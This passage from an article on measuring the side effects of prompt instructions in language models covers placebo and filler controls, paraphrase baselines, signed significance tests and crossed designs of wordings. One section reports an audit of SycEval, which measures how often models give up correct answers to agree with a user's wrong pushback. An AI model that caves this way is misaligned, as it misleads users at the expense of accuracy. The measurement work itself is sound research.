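Unlike a filler sentence, an irrelevant instruction tells the model to do something, so it can show whether the mere presence of a command matters. For example, Claude Code's instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" could be matched with an invented control, "keep captions on printed posters to ≤25 words". The control has the same verb, symbol and number, but a coding agent should never need to apply it. The model might still write less because of it, which measuring the length of the outputs would reveal.

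Longer instructions need more careful matching. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) paired each data-science skill with a control skill about arranging a shared office-supply station. Each control had the same kind of layout as the original, with steps, examples and reference notes, and its token count was within 1% of the original's under two tokenizers.

A placebo can also keep the layout of a prompt and remove its useful information. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small models repair code better when the prompt describes errors from failed attempts. The placebo kept the task and the surrounding instructions but replaced the facts about errors with an empty block of the same shape. The models produced at least one program that passed the visible tests in 10 of 40 hard cases with the real information and in 12 with the placebo. This gives no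 evidence that the error information helped, although 40 cases are too few to show that the two prompts work equally well.

İşcan set two conditions in advance for attributing an improvement to the prompt's content. The real prompt had to beat the baseline by a set margin and the placebos by another. Meeting only the first condition would count as evidence for an effect of the prompt's form. This rule guards against the mistake in the Popper example, where the large gain over no skill was little evidence that the Popper content helped.

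The rule fails if the placebo is unfairly bad. In İşcan's pilot, the placebo lacked the programming task as well as the error information, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan corrected this before the main comparison. Reading the finished prompts side by side is an easy way to catch such errors.

Real content can work better than a placebo. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) describes an earlier code-repair experiment that compared facts from running the failed code with generic bullet points. Across 290 cases, the models solved a net 15 more with the facts. Both prompts contained the failed code and the same number of bullets, but İşcan did not match their exact length, vocabulary or quantity of numbers. The difference also reversed in a small separate sample, which weakens the evidence that the content helped.

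A control supports conclusions only about the outcome measured with it. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied illusory correlations, or associations that the evidence doesn't support. In one task, models read statements about two groups of animals with the same proportion of good deeds, then chose a teammate from one of them. The models mostly chose the group with more statements. A reminder to compare proportions raised the other group's share of choices from 17% to 25% for a Llama model and from 11% to 24% for a Gemma model.

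Mai and colleagues then wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length, which asked the model only to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. They compared how the two reminders changed features inside the model, which are patterns of activity that people had labelled with topics such as "negative behaviours". The placeholder changed these features less, or less consistently, than the real reminder did. This is evidence that length doesn't explain the internal changes, but the comparison didn't cover the models' choices, which the placeholder may have changed.

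A control prompt meant to be neutral can itself shift a model's answers. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether telling a model that a user likes risk also changes unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. In one test, they described the liking for risk under an invented name, and it shifted answers towards vivid or unusual options by 0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the control, they gave another invented name an arbitrary meaning, a preference for options with short names that came early in the list. The control shifted answers by 0.80 towards the plain options, although they had decided beforehand that a neutral control should shift them by less than 0.10.

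The arbitrary rule was evidently relevant to the choices, perhaps because plain options tended to have shorter names. Subtracting this control from the real effect would have given a difference of 1.69, almost twice the shift from the base prompt. Ren and colleagues could see the problem because they had compared the control with a prompt that described no persona.

A separate test of five open models used a code that the prompt explicitly described as meaningless. The code still moved answers to the unrelated questions by 1.59 on a log-odds scale, compared with 9.06 for the plain statement that the user likes risk.

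Ordinary but irrelevant traits worked better. Ren and colleagues described the user as punctual or detail-oriented and asked for ratings on seven-point scales. The risk-seeking persona moved ratings away from the middle of the scale in 99% of cases, compared with 12% for the irrelevant traits. For one model, a question about the energy of a playlist was an exception, and a researcher who tested the control with only that question could have mistaken the result for a general effect.

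### Moving the instruction: the SycEval audit

The same instruction can have a different effect at a different point in a conversation. Gupta and colleagues found this in a September 2026 audit of SycEval, a benchmark that measures sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In SycEval, the model answers a question and then receives a scripted message disputing its answer. The benchmark records whether the model adopts the user's answer.

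The audit found two confounds in SycEval's prompts. The first is in its comparison of objections made before the model answers with objections made after. At the two weakest levels of pushback, only the early objections named an alternative answer, so any difference in results could come from the timing or from the named answer. The second concerns an output-format instruction, which tells the model how to reply so that a program can mark the answer.

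To study the second confound, Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. In all five arms, the user argued for the same wrong answer, and the model then had to choose a letter. The table gives the added text and the percentage of final answers in which each model gave in to the user.

| Arm | Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
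|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASELINE | None | 43.3 | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| FILLER | "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", in the pushback | 44.5 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| CONCISE | A request for the correct answer in a concise response, in the pushback | 37.0 | 0.7 | 68.2 |
| TURN2_LOCK | "Reply with only the single letter of your answer", in the pushback | 33.2 | 7.8 | 80.1 |
| TURN1_LOCK | "Answer with only the single letter of the correct option", in the question | 47.5 | 0.0 | 73.2 |

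Comparing the last two arms tests the effect of the instruction's position. On the 36 questions that both Qwen models had answered correctly, moving the letter-only instruction from the pushback to the question raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The difference between the two shifts was significant (p = 0.0059). The rise for Qwen2.5-3B is larger here than in the table because the table covers all 42 of that model's questions.

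That p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Qwen3-4B's shift was not significant on its own (p = 0.10), and Qwen2.5-3B's was no longer significant when all 42 questions were included (p = 0.085). After a standard correction for multiple tests, the difference between the models remains significant if the correction covers only the six tests Gupta and colleagues chose as their main ones, but not if it covers the 13 tests in the position experiment or all 41 in the paper.

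Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions also differed in wording. The version in the question used "answer" instead of "reply", referred to "the correct option" and ended with the cue "Answer:". They argue that a difference in wording should have pushed both models in the same direction. This isn't convincing, because the earlier comparisons of JSON and Markdown showed that a change of format can help one model and hurt another.

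A second experiment removed this problem by keeping the instruction's wording the same and changing its position. It used SycEval's own free-form questions, and another model judged the replies. Moving the instruction into the question lowered caving by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B (p = 0.0025). For Qwen3-4B, caving changed by +0.7 points, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points in either direction.

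This replication shows that position can matter when the text stays the same, and that its effect depends on the model. It didn't reproduce the reversal, since one model's results changed and the other's hardly did. It also used Llama in place of Qwen2.5-3B, so differences in wording may still explain part of the multiple-choice result. The comparison between models was also less controlled, because each model received pushbacks written in response to its own answers.

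Moving an instruction can change how a model follows it. Llama's median reply to the pushback was one character long when the letter-only instruction was in the pushback, and 284 characters long when the instruction was in the question. Llama may have stopped following the instruction, or taken it to apply only to its first answer. An experimenter who moves a brevity request should therefore check output length before attributing a change in accuracy to position alone.

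The FILLER arm is just as useful for Llama, where the apparent direction of the effect depends on the comparison prompt. The CONCISE instruction seems to raise caving by 8.7 points over the baseline, but the filler, which matches it in length to within one token, raises caving by 10.5 points. Compared with the filler, the instruction lowers caving by 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

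The filler may not be neutral either. A user who has been looking at the question again may seem more likely to be right, which could make the pushback more persuasive. The same filler had almost no effect on Llama's overall rate in the free-form test, which was 35.1% without it and 35.5% with it.

### Asking for the opposite

An opposite instruction keeps the subject and reverses the request. For the Claude Code limit, changing "≤25 words" to "≥25 words" would keep the instruction's length, position and nearly all its wording the same. If the first version lowered accuracy and the second didn't, the direction of the request would be a likely cause. If both lowered it, any word limit might distract the model, but very short and very long text could also lower accuracy for different reasons.

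The difference between two opposite instructions can't replace a comparison with the base prompt. Suppose accuracy is 80% under the base prompt, 78% with a request for brevity and 83% with a request for detail. The two instructions differ by 5 points, but asking for brevity lowers accuracy by only 2. The other 3 points are the gain from asking for detail.

An opposite instruction can also seem to do nothing because the base prompt already asks for the same thing. In Ren and colleagues' main test, describing the user as cautious had no significant effect on unrelated choices in any of eight models. The base prompt described someone who preferred "low-risk, safe options" and was careful about safety, so the models already chose plain options almost every time.

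Ren and colleagues then removed those two descriptions from the base prompt and tested six open models. The cautious persona now lowered the probability of choosing the more vivid option by 10 to 46 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points under the original prompt. A similar problem could affect the "≥25 words" version in Claude Code, because Opus 4.7 already tended to write at length.

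### Splitting a 4-point drop

To see how to read several arms together, suppose a model answers 1,000 items and scores 82.0% with the base prompt, 80.5% with a length-matched filler and 78.0% with the instruction. Between any two arms, about 80 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so each paired difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

| Contrast | Difference | 95% interval | What it supports |
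|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction minus base | −4.0 | −5.7 to −2.3 | Adding this exact instruction lowers the score |
| Filler minus base | −1.5 | −3.3 to +0.3 | Adding this filler may lower the score |
| Instruction minus filler | −2.5 | −4.2 to −0.8 | The instruction does more harm than this filler |

The first contrast estimates the effect of removing the instruction in deployment, which should recover about 4 points. The other two split the drop into 1.5 points that the filler reproduces and 2.5 that it doesn't. Each of these figures comes from one particular sentence, so they are not general estimates of the effects of length and content.

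The first section split the shift into a content effect, a wording effect and noise: *D*ᵥ = *C* + *W*ᵥ + *e*. *C* is an average over wordings that all add text to the prompt, so it still includes any effect that added text has in general. Let *L* be the average shift from all fillers of the same length in the same place, and let *U* be the amount by which the chosen filler departs from that average. The difference between the instruction and the filler is then

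*D*ᵥ − *D*(filler) = (*C* − *L*) + (*W*ᵥ − *U*) + noise

The experimenter wants to estimate *C* − *L*, the effect of the request beyond that of extra text. The 2.5-point difference also includes the wording effects of both sentences. If this filler happens to be unusually harmful, the instruction will look better than it should.

Testing more fillers shows how much the choice of filler matters. Suppose three others score 82.0%, 79.0% and 81.5%. None of the 4-point drop would seem to come from added text if the first of these were the only control, but 3 points would if the second were. The average of all four fillers is 80.75%, which is 2.75 points above the score with the instruction.

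Averaging over fillers reduces the influence of *U*, but *W*ᵥ remains because the instruction still has only one wording. Paraphrases can help estimate how large a wording effect to expect, and testing several versions of the instruction can reduce that effect's influence on the result.

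## Testing the instruction against ordinary paraphrasing

A paraphrase keeps the request and changes the words, so it shows how much a model's output changes when the task stays the same. Yang and colleagues use this amount as a paraphrase baseline, attributing an effect to an edit's content only if the edit changes the output more than paraphrasing a similar amount of text does.

Their experiments edit text already in the prompt, for example by changing a patient from a man to a woman. An added instruction is new text, so the method needs some changes before it can test one.

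### How the method works

The test has five steps:

1. Make the targeted edit. In the medical experiments, this meant swapping every gendered word in the description of a patient.
2. Measure the size of the edit by counting the tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces, and dividing by the number of tokens in the original.
3. Have another language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share of tokens. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target.
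4. Run the model under test on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase, and measure how far the output moves from the original in each case.
5. Compare the two movements item by item, and test whether the edit's is larger on average.

In one description of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single token. The matching paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the added instruction does, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the tokens in 100 patient descriptions and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. As the paraphrases grew, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% when the question was whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% when it was whether the patient needed a clinic visit. A third question, about tests and referrals,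 showed no trend because the model answered yes for almost every patient. A one-word edit would look harmless next to a paraphrase that rewrote 40% of the text, even if that word mattered.

### Measures of size and direction

The simplest measure of change is the flip rate. If *a*ᵢ is the answer to item *i* under the original prompt and *a*ᵢ′ is the answer under the changed one, then over *n* items

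flip rate = (number of items where *a*ᵢ′ ≠ *a*ᵢ) / *n*

The flip rate misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) picks these up by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer. Let *P* be the probabilities under the original prompt, *Q* those under the changed prompt, and *M* the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

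where each sum runs over the possible answers *k*. JSD is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the likeliest answer stays the same but JSD is 0.021. A rise from 85% to 95% also gives 0.021, because JSD and the flip rate both ignore direction.

A regression coefficient can capture direction. One of Yang and colleagues' experiments asked whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. Let *y* be the log-odds of "professor", ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 if the edit turns a man's biography into a woman's, and −1 if it does the reverse. The regression is

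Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is *y* after the gender swap minus *y* after the paraphrase, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose one swap from man to woman gives a difference of −0.6, and one from woman to man gives +0.4. Multiplying each by its *d*ᵢ gives −0.6 and −0.4, and their average is β = −0.5. The negative sign means that the model associates professors with men.

An added instruction usually has no reverse, so *d*ᵢ is 1 for every item and β is the average paired difference. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is the change in accuracy.

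### The medical experiments

Yang and colleagues selected 919 multiple-choice medical questions from the MedQA benchmark on which the patient's gender should make no difference to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27), though the 14.9% alone would look like evidence of bias.

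A version with 70 billion parameters gave a different result. The swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038). The difference in JSD was also significant (p = 0.016). The larger model's answers varied less overall, which makes a small effect of gender easier to detect.

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama 3.1 models. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Using five measures of change, they ran 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller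 model.

The figure of 120 overstates the evidence, because the five measures summarise the same outputs. Colourful language beat the baseline in two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The sample was also small. If paraphrasing flips 5 of 100 answers, an edit must flip roughly 7 to 12 more to pass the corrected threshold, depending on how many of the same answers both edits change.

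GPT-5.2 couldn't always write paraphrases that changed as much text as the larger edits did. The uncertain and colourful versions typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. Among edits that changed over 20%, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough to the target size. The rest changed too little, which makes the baseline easier to exceed, so the mismatch can't explain why uncertain language failed to exceed it. The mismatch may have made it easier for colourful language to exceed the baseline, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target size.

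Repeating the original prompt takes less work than paraphrasing it, but more effects exceed this baseline. When Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations changed the answers by more than sampling noise. Twelve of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Some of the 12 may have fallen short because the paraphrase test was more demanding and used different statistics, and Yang and colleagues don't separate these causes.

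*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) makes a more even comparison in an audit of stereotypes in eight models. Answers disagreed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings of a question and in 6.3% across three identical repeats, so rewording adds to the variation found by repeating the same question.

### The controls and a bias that passed the test

A test that rejects most effects might be unable to detect any, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, while paraphrasing flipped almost none. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no more change than under paraphrasing, and the fifth showed a barely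 significant difference (p = 0.046).

A side effect of a few points is far from both of these extremes. Simulations covered some of the range between them, and JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. However, the simulated effects shifted answers in random directions, so they provide little evidence of how well the test would detect a consistent loss of accuracy.

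The experiment on professors and nurses is more informative about small effects with a consistent direction. It used 4,472 biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both Qwen3 models tested, and chance could not plausibly explain the result. A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%.

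The models were rarely undecided, though, so the clear bias shown by the signed coefficient seldom changed the answer on this task. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

### Equal flip rates can hide a loss of accuracy

The flip rate can also miss an effect that matters in practice. Suppose a model answers 500 items under the base prompt, a paraphrase of it, and the base prompt with an instruction added.

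| Change to the base prompt | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35 (7%) | 35 (7%) | 14% | 0 |
| Added instruction | 50 (10%) | 20 (4%) | 14% | −6 points |

An experimenter who tested only flip rates would find no difference between the instruction and the paraphrase, and would miss a loss of 6 points.

The same thing happens with real models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, studied ways of running a model with less precise numbers to save computing power. On about 25,000 questions, one method switched 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers between right and wrong without changing accuracy. Another switched 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. Rerunning the unmodified model switched 1.3%.

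Kübler and colleagues use a signed version of the test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let *b* be the number of marks that change from right to wrong, and *c* the number that change from wrong to right. If the change of prompt has no overall effect on accuracy, each changed mark is equally likely to go either way. The test measures how unlikely the observed share *b*/(*b* + *c*) would then be. In the table, the instruction's share is 50 out of 70, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

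Kübler and colleagues count only losses as evidence, because they want to know whether a model has got worse. A side effect can also be a gain, so the test should be two-sided unless the experimenter predicted a loss before seeing the results.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used McNemar's test to study added instructions. They combined output formats, developer personas and urgent language in prompts for 164 programming problems. Each constraint had one wording at each level of intensity, and the prompts grew longer as constraints were added, which they acknowledge as a confound. A signed test can show whether accuracy rose or fell, but explaining the change requires a suitable comparison prompt.

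The paraphrase can serve as that prompt. In the example, suppose 100 items are marked differently under the two prompts, with 65 answered correctly only under the paraphrase and 35 only under the instruction. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the instruction did worse than this particular rewording.

Most of Yang and colleagues' null results come from unsigned tests. The clearest example is their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios that vary a person's age, race and gender. For the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 contrasts, including this one, changed the output significantly more than paraphrasing did.

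That doesn't rule out a bias with a consistent direction. If race always shifts the answer towards yes, and paraphrasing shifts it equally far but in either direction, JSD will be the same for both. Yang and colleagues didn't use their regression here because each contrast compares one description with a fixed reference instead of reversing an attribute. They could still have tested whether the average shift differed from the average shift under paraphrasing.

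Losses and gains can also cancel out in the score, so an experiment should report each separately. Readers can then calculate both the flip rate and the change in accuracy from the two figures.

### Adapting the test to an inserted instruction

It is less clear how to match the size of an edit when the edit inserts text. A 30-token instruction changes 1% of a 3,000-token prompt and 60% of a 50-token one. A paraphrase can also replace 30 tokens, but it needn't lengthen the prompt and shouldn't add a command. The two edits then involve the same number of tokens but aren't equally disruptive.

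Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, found that the kind of edit can matter as much as its size. They reworded some questions and changed others by reordering them, reformatting them or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Among edits of similar size, rewording changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the other edits did. If insertions generally disturb a model less than rewording does, a paraphrase baseline is too strict a test of whether an added instruction has side effects.

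The gap nearly vanished on a model that Zhang and Guo had held out for a final check. It was 1.1 points on the tasks where they expected a gap and 0.4 on a task where they didn't. Because the gap varies between models, an experimenter can't correct for the kind of edit by subtracting a fixed amount.

A filler sentence is closer to an inserted instruction than a paraphrase is. As a second baseline in MedPerturb, Yang and colleagues placed "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each description. Colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the filler did, compared with 17 points more often than paraphrases did. Uncertain language, which had never beaten the paraphrases, also had significant effects relative to the filler. But the filler was much shorter than these edits, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

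The choice of baseline can affect a signed test too. In an experiment on pain treatment, Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, treated Asian patients differently from white ones. The regression coefficient was −0.087 (p < 0.001) when the baseline was a filler sentence and −0.004 (p = 0.43) when it was a paraphrase.

It makes sense to test an inserted instruction against both baselines. A filler of the same length in the same place controls for the insertion, and a paraphrase of the base prompt shows how sensitive the model is to rewording. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) shows the problem with having neither. In one of its tests, adding any of several personas to the prompt reversed the model's choice. The test had no meaningless prefix matched for length, punctuation and position, so it couldn't separate the effect of the personas' meaning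 from the disruption caused by adding text.

The number of paraphrases also matters more for a system prompt than it did for Yang and colleagues, who wrote a separate paraphrase for every item, so the quirks of individual wordings tended to average out. Each paraphrase of a system prompt applies to every item, so the experimenter needs several paraphrases of the base prompt to see how much rewording usually shifts the results.

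A simple test is to rank the instruction's effect on accuracy among the effects of paraphrasing the base prompt. Suppose ten paraphrases change accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.5 points, and the instruction changes it by −4 points. If the instruction were no different from a paraphrase, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of causing the largest loss. That is about 9%, so even this clear-looking result misses the usual 5% threshold. With 19 paraphrases, the chance would fall to 1 in 20, which meets the threshold.

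*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) made a similar comparison for larger differences between prompts. It tested four prompt designs for simulating participants in psychology studies, and three wordings of one of those designs. For one model, scores on one study varied by 2.4 points across the wordings and 3.2 across the designs. On another study, they varied by 6.0 points across the wordings and 13.0 across the designs. The range of four scores tends to be about 20% wider than the range of three, even if all come from the same distribution. After allowing for that, the first study shows almost no effect of design beyond that of wording, but the second still shows a sizeable one.

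An effect larger than both baselines would show that the instruction does more than a typical rewording or filler, but finding out whether its content or its phrasing causes the effect still requires testing the same instruction in other wordings.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

If some paraphrases change the prompt's meaning, they will change answers for legitimate reasons, which inflates the baseline and makes the test too strict. Yang and colleagues accept this objection and note that even a small wording change in a medical description can alter the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable.

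How often a paraphrase changes the meaning depends on the text and on the checks. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), people reviewed about 1,250 paraphrases that had already passed automatic checks and agreed that the meaning was the same for more than 92% of them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared paraphrased chains of reasoning with the originals and judged 98% equivalent in science but 92% in logic, where the paraphrases sometimes lost fine distinctions.

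If 8% of paraphrases are faulty and half of those change the answer, they would add as much as 4 points to the baseline's flip rate. The gender swap in MedQA exceeded its baseline by only 0.8 points for the smaller model, so errors that large could hide a real effect. They make a null result less convincing but don't weaken a positive one, because the instruction's flip rate exceeded a baseline that was already inflated.

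Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't solve this problem, because two paraphrases can match on that count while only one of them changes the meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, compared the size of many kinds of edit with a model's judgements of whether the meaning had stayed the same, and found only a modest correlation (−0.37).

Paraphrases of a system prompt are easier to check, because an experiment needs perhaps twenty of them instead of one for every item. Someone who knows the task can read them all and discard the faulty ones before seeing any results. Discarding paraphrases after seeing the results would let the experimenter lower the baseline by removing those that caused the largest shifts.

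### What a null result rules out

An instruction whose measured effect doesn't exceed the paraphrase baseline may still have a side effect that the experiment was too small to detect. In the table above, the paraphrase left accuracy unchanged and had a flip rate of 14%. With 500 items, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about ±3.3 points. If an instruction had given the same result, the experiment would have ruled out a 6-point loss in accuracy but not a 2-point loss.

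An equivalence test makes this limit explicit. The experimenter decides beforehand what change would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data exclude anything larger. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a standard formula for the number of items needed:

*n* = *K* × *f* / *m*²

Here *f* is the flip rate and *m* is the largest acceptable change, both written as fractions. The constant *K* depends on how likely the test should be to pass if accuracy hasn't changed. Singh sets *K* to 6.18, intending an 80% chance of passing. But the test has to rule out both a loss and a gain larger than *m*, so the chance with that constant is only about 60%. An 80% chance needs a constant of about 8.56. With a flip rate of 14%, showing that accuracy has moved by no more than 2 points then takes about 3,000 items, rather than the 2,164 Singh calculates. A limit of 1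 point takes about 12,000. Both numbers would be higher if the true change weren't zero. Singh applies the formula to models and their compressed copies, but it works for any two arms run on the same items.

A null result sometimes needs extra data before it usefully limits how large an effect could be. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) re-examined a published claim that models treat minority applicants differently when rating them one at a time than when ranking them side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Further data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one for hiring, but the ranking results for lending and triage weren't precise enough to do so.

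### Testing without token probabilities

JSD needs the probabilities of the possible answers, which many commercial models don't provide. Yang and colleagues give Claude as an example. Next-token probabilities also mean little when the output is an essay or a long program, because there is no short list of answers to compare.

Repeated sampling is a substitute, though it takes a lot of compute. If 7 of 10 sampled answers are yes, the experimenter can estimate the probability of yes as 70%. For a single item, that estimate has a standard error of about 14 points, so the method needs many items or many samples.

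Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare whole free-text answers in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They sample several answers to each of two prompts and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare how similar answers to the first prompt are to each other with how similar they are to answers to the second. To test whether the difference could be chance, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the prompts and recalculate the difference.

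This compares an edit's effect only with sampling noise, and most of the edits in MedPerturb also exceeded that noise. To use it with a paraphrase baseline, the experimenter would have to measure the shift caused by paraphrasing in the same way and compare the two shifts. The result still wouldn't show whether the edit made the answers better or worse, because it measures only the difference in meaning.

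Most claims about side effects concern accuracy on tasks such as mathematics or code, and testing them does not require probabilities. The signed test uses only right-or-wrong marks for the same items in each arm.

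## Writing several versions of the instruction

A crossed design is the most direct way to answer the content question. The experimenter writes several versions of both the instruction and the base prompt, then runs every combination on the same items.

### A grid of wordings

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a 100-word cap on answers lowers accuracy. The developer writes four versions of the cap and three versions of the base prompt, then runs each base prompt alone and with each version of the cap, which makes 15 arms. In these invented results, the top row gives the accuracy without the cap as a percentage, and the other rows give the change in percentage points after adding each version of the cap.

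| | Base A | Base B | Base C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (accuracy) | 82 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| "Answer in at most 100 words." | −4 | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| "Keep your answer to 100 words or fewer." | −3 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| "Do not use more than 100 words in your answer." | −4 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| "100 words is the maximum length for your answer." | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Average change | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

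Each change is the difference in score between two runs of the same base version. Base A scores 2 points higher than base B before the developer adds a cap, but subtracting within a column removes that gap.

Averaged across each row, three versions of the cap lower accuracy by 3 or 4 points and the fourth makes no difference. The overall average of −2.5 estimates the content effect *C* from the first section, and how far each row's average is above or below it estimates that version's wording effect *W*ᵥ. Both estimates still contain noise.

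The column averages show whether the effect depends on the surrounding prompt. They range only from −2 to −3, so rewording the base prompt makes little difference here. But all four changes in a column are measured against the same run without the cap, so chance error in that run would shift the whole column. For that reason, it is worth sampling more answers in the three arms without the cap than in the others.

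The fourth version gains 2 points with base C, where the row and column averages would predict no change. The two may interact in an unusual way, but a cell based on 500 items can easily have a standard error of more than a point, and one cell out of twelve will often stand out by chance. The developer should rerun that combination before trying to explain it.

A grid is useful only if its arms differ only in the factors that label it. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) tested all four combinations of English and Norwegian questions and answers, but its prompts included an instruction such as "answer in Norwegian:" only when the two languages differed. Comparing English and Norwegian answers to the same English question therefore confounds the language of the answer with the presence of an instruction. Adding "answer in English:"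 to the condition with English questions and English answers would have removed this confound.

### The same request at the same dose

Every version has to state the same requirement, apply to the same text, be equally forceful, and allow the same form of answer. The table shows whether some candidate rewordings of "Answer in at most 100 words." meet these conditions.

| Candidate | Same request? | Reason |
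|---|---|---|
| "Keep your answer to 100 words or fewer." | Yes | It sets the same limit on the same text |
| "Be brief." | No | It changes the demand by giving no limit |
| "Answer in about 100 words." | No | It changes the demand by discouraging much shorter answers |
| "Use at most 100 words, including your reasoning." | No | It widens the scope |
| "Try to stay within 100 words." | No | It weakens the request |
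| "Give only the final result, in at most 100 words." | No | It rules out an explanation |

"Be brief" and "at most 100 words" can shorten a response by different amounts. A model that normally writes 80 words already meets the 100-word limit, but would still have to write less to follow "be brief". A model that normally writes 800 words must cut almost 90% to meet the limit, but might stop at 400 if told to be brief. A difference in accuracy between the two prompts could therefore come entirely from the difference in response length.

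A model asked to reword a length limit can easily make it stricter or looser. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists several ways to obtain short responses, including an exact word count, an upper limit, a range, a phrase such as "short and to the point", and a sentence limit. All are reasonable ways to control length, but a 60-word answer would satisfy an upper limit of 100 words and fail a requirement of exactly 100.

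The strength of the instruction can also vary within a single study. Hakim set word limits for mathematics and reading comprehension, but on multiple-choice questions asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation". The multiple-choice wording fixes the form of the answer as well as its length, so the results for different tasks don't measure the effect of the same brevity request.

Someone who wants to study brevity in general can vary the strictness of the word cap separately from its wording, by writing several paraphrases each of a 50-word, a 100-word and a 200-word cap. Differences between paraphrases of the same cap then reflect wording, and differences between the averages for the three caps reflect strictness.

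### Generating and screening candidates

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-prompt evaluation, which scores models on a large set of paraphrases of each instruction. Benchmarks usually gave each task one instruction template, a fixed text with a gap for the test item. The paper compared 20 models (16 open and 4 from OpenAI) on 39 tasks, using many templates per task and about 6.5 million instances.

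GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the paraphrases for 25 of the tasks using three methods. It reworded the original template, described the task and then wrote new templates from that description, or did the describing and writing in three separate calls. One member of the team read every paraphrase, and a second checked 375 of them. The first reader accepted 90% of the paraphrases for LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and 84% for the harder tasks of BIG-bench Hard. No method was consistently the most reliable. Describing the task first produced 96% acceptable paraphrases on LMENTRY but only 81% on BIG-bench Hard.

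Including the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models, so Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that nobody needs to check paraphrases by hand. Their conclusion makes sense when a study averages over about 200 templates per task and a faulty template affects every model. It doesn't apply to a side-effect study with five versions of an instruction, where one faulty version makes up a fifth of the average.

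For a small set of versions, the following procedure takes little time:

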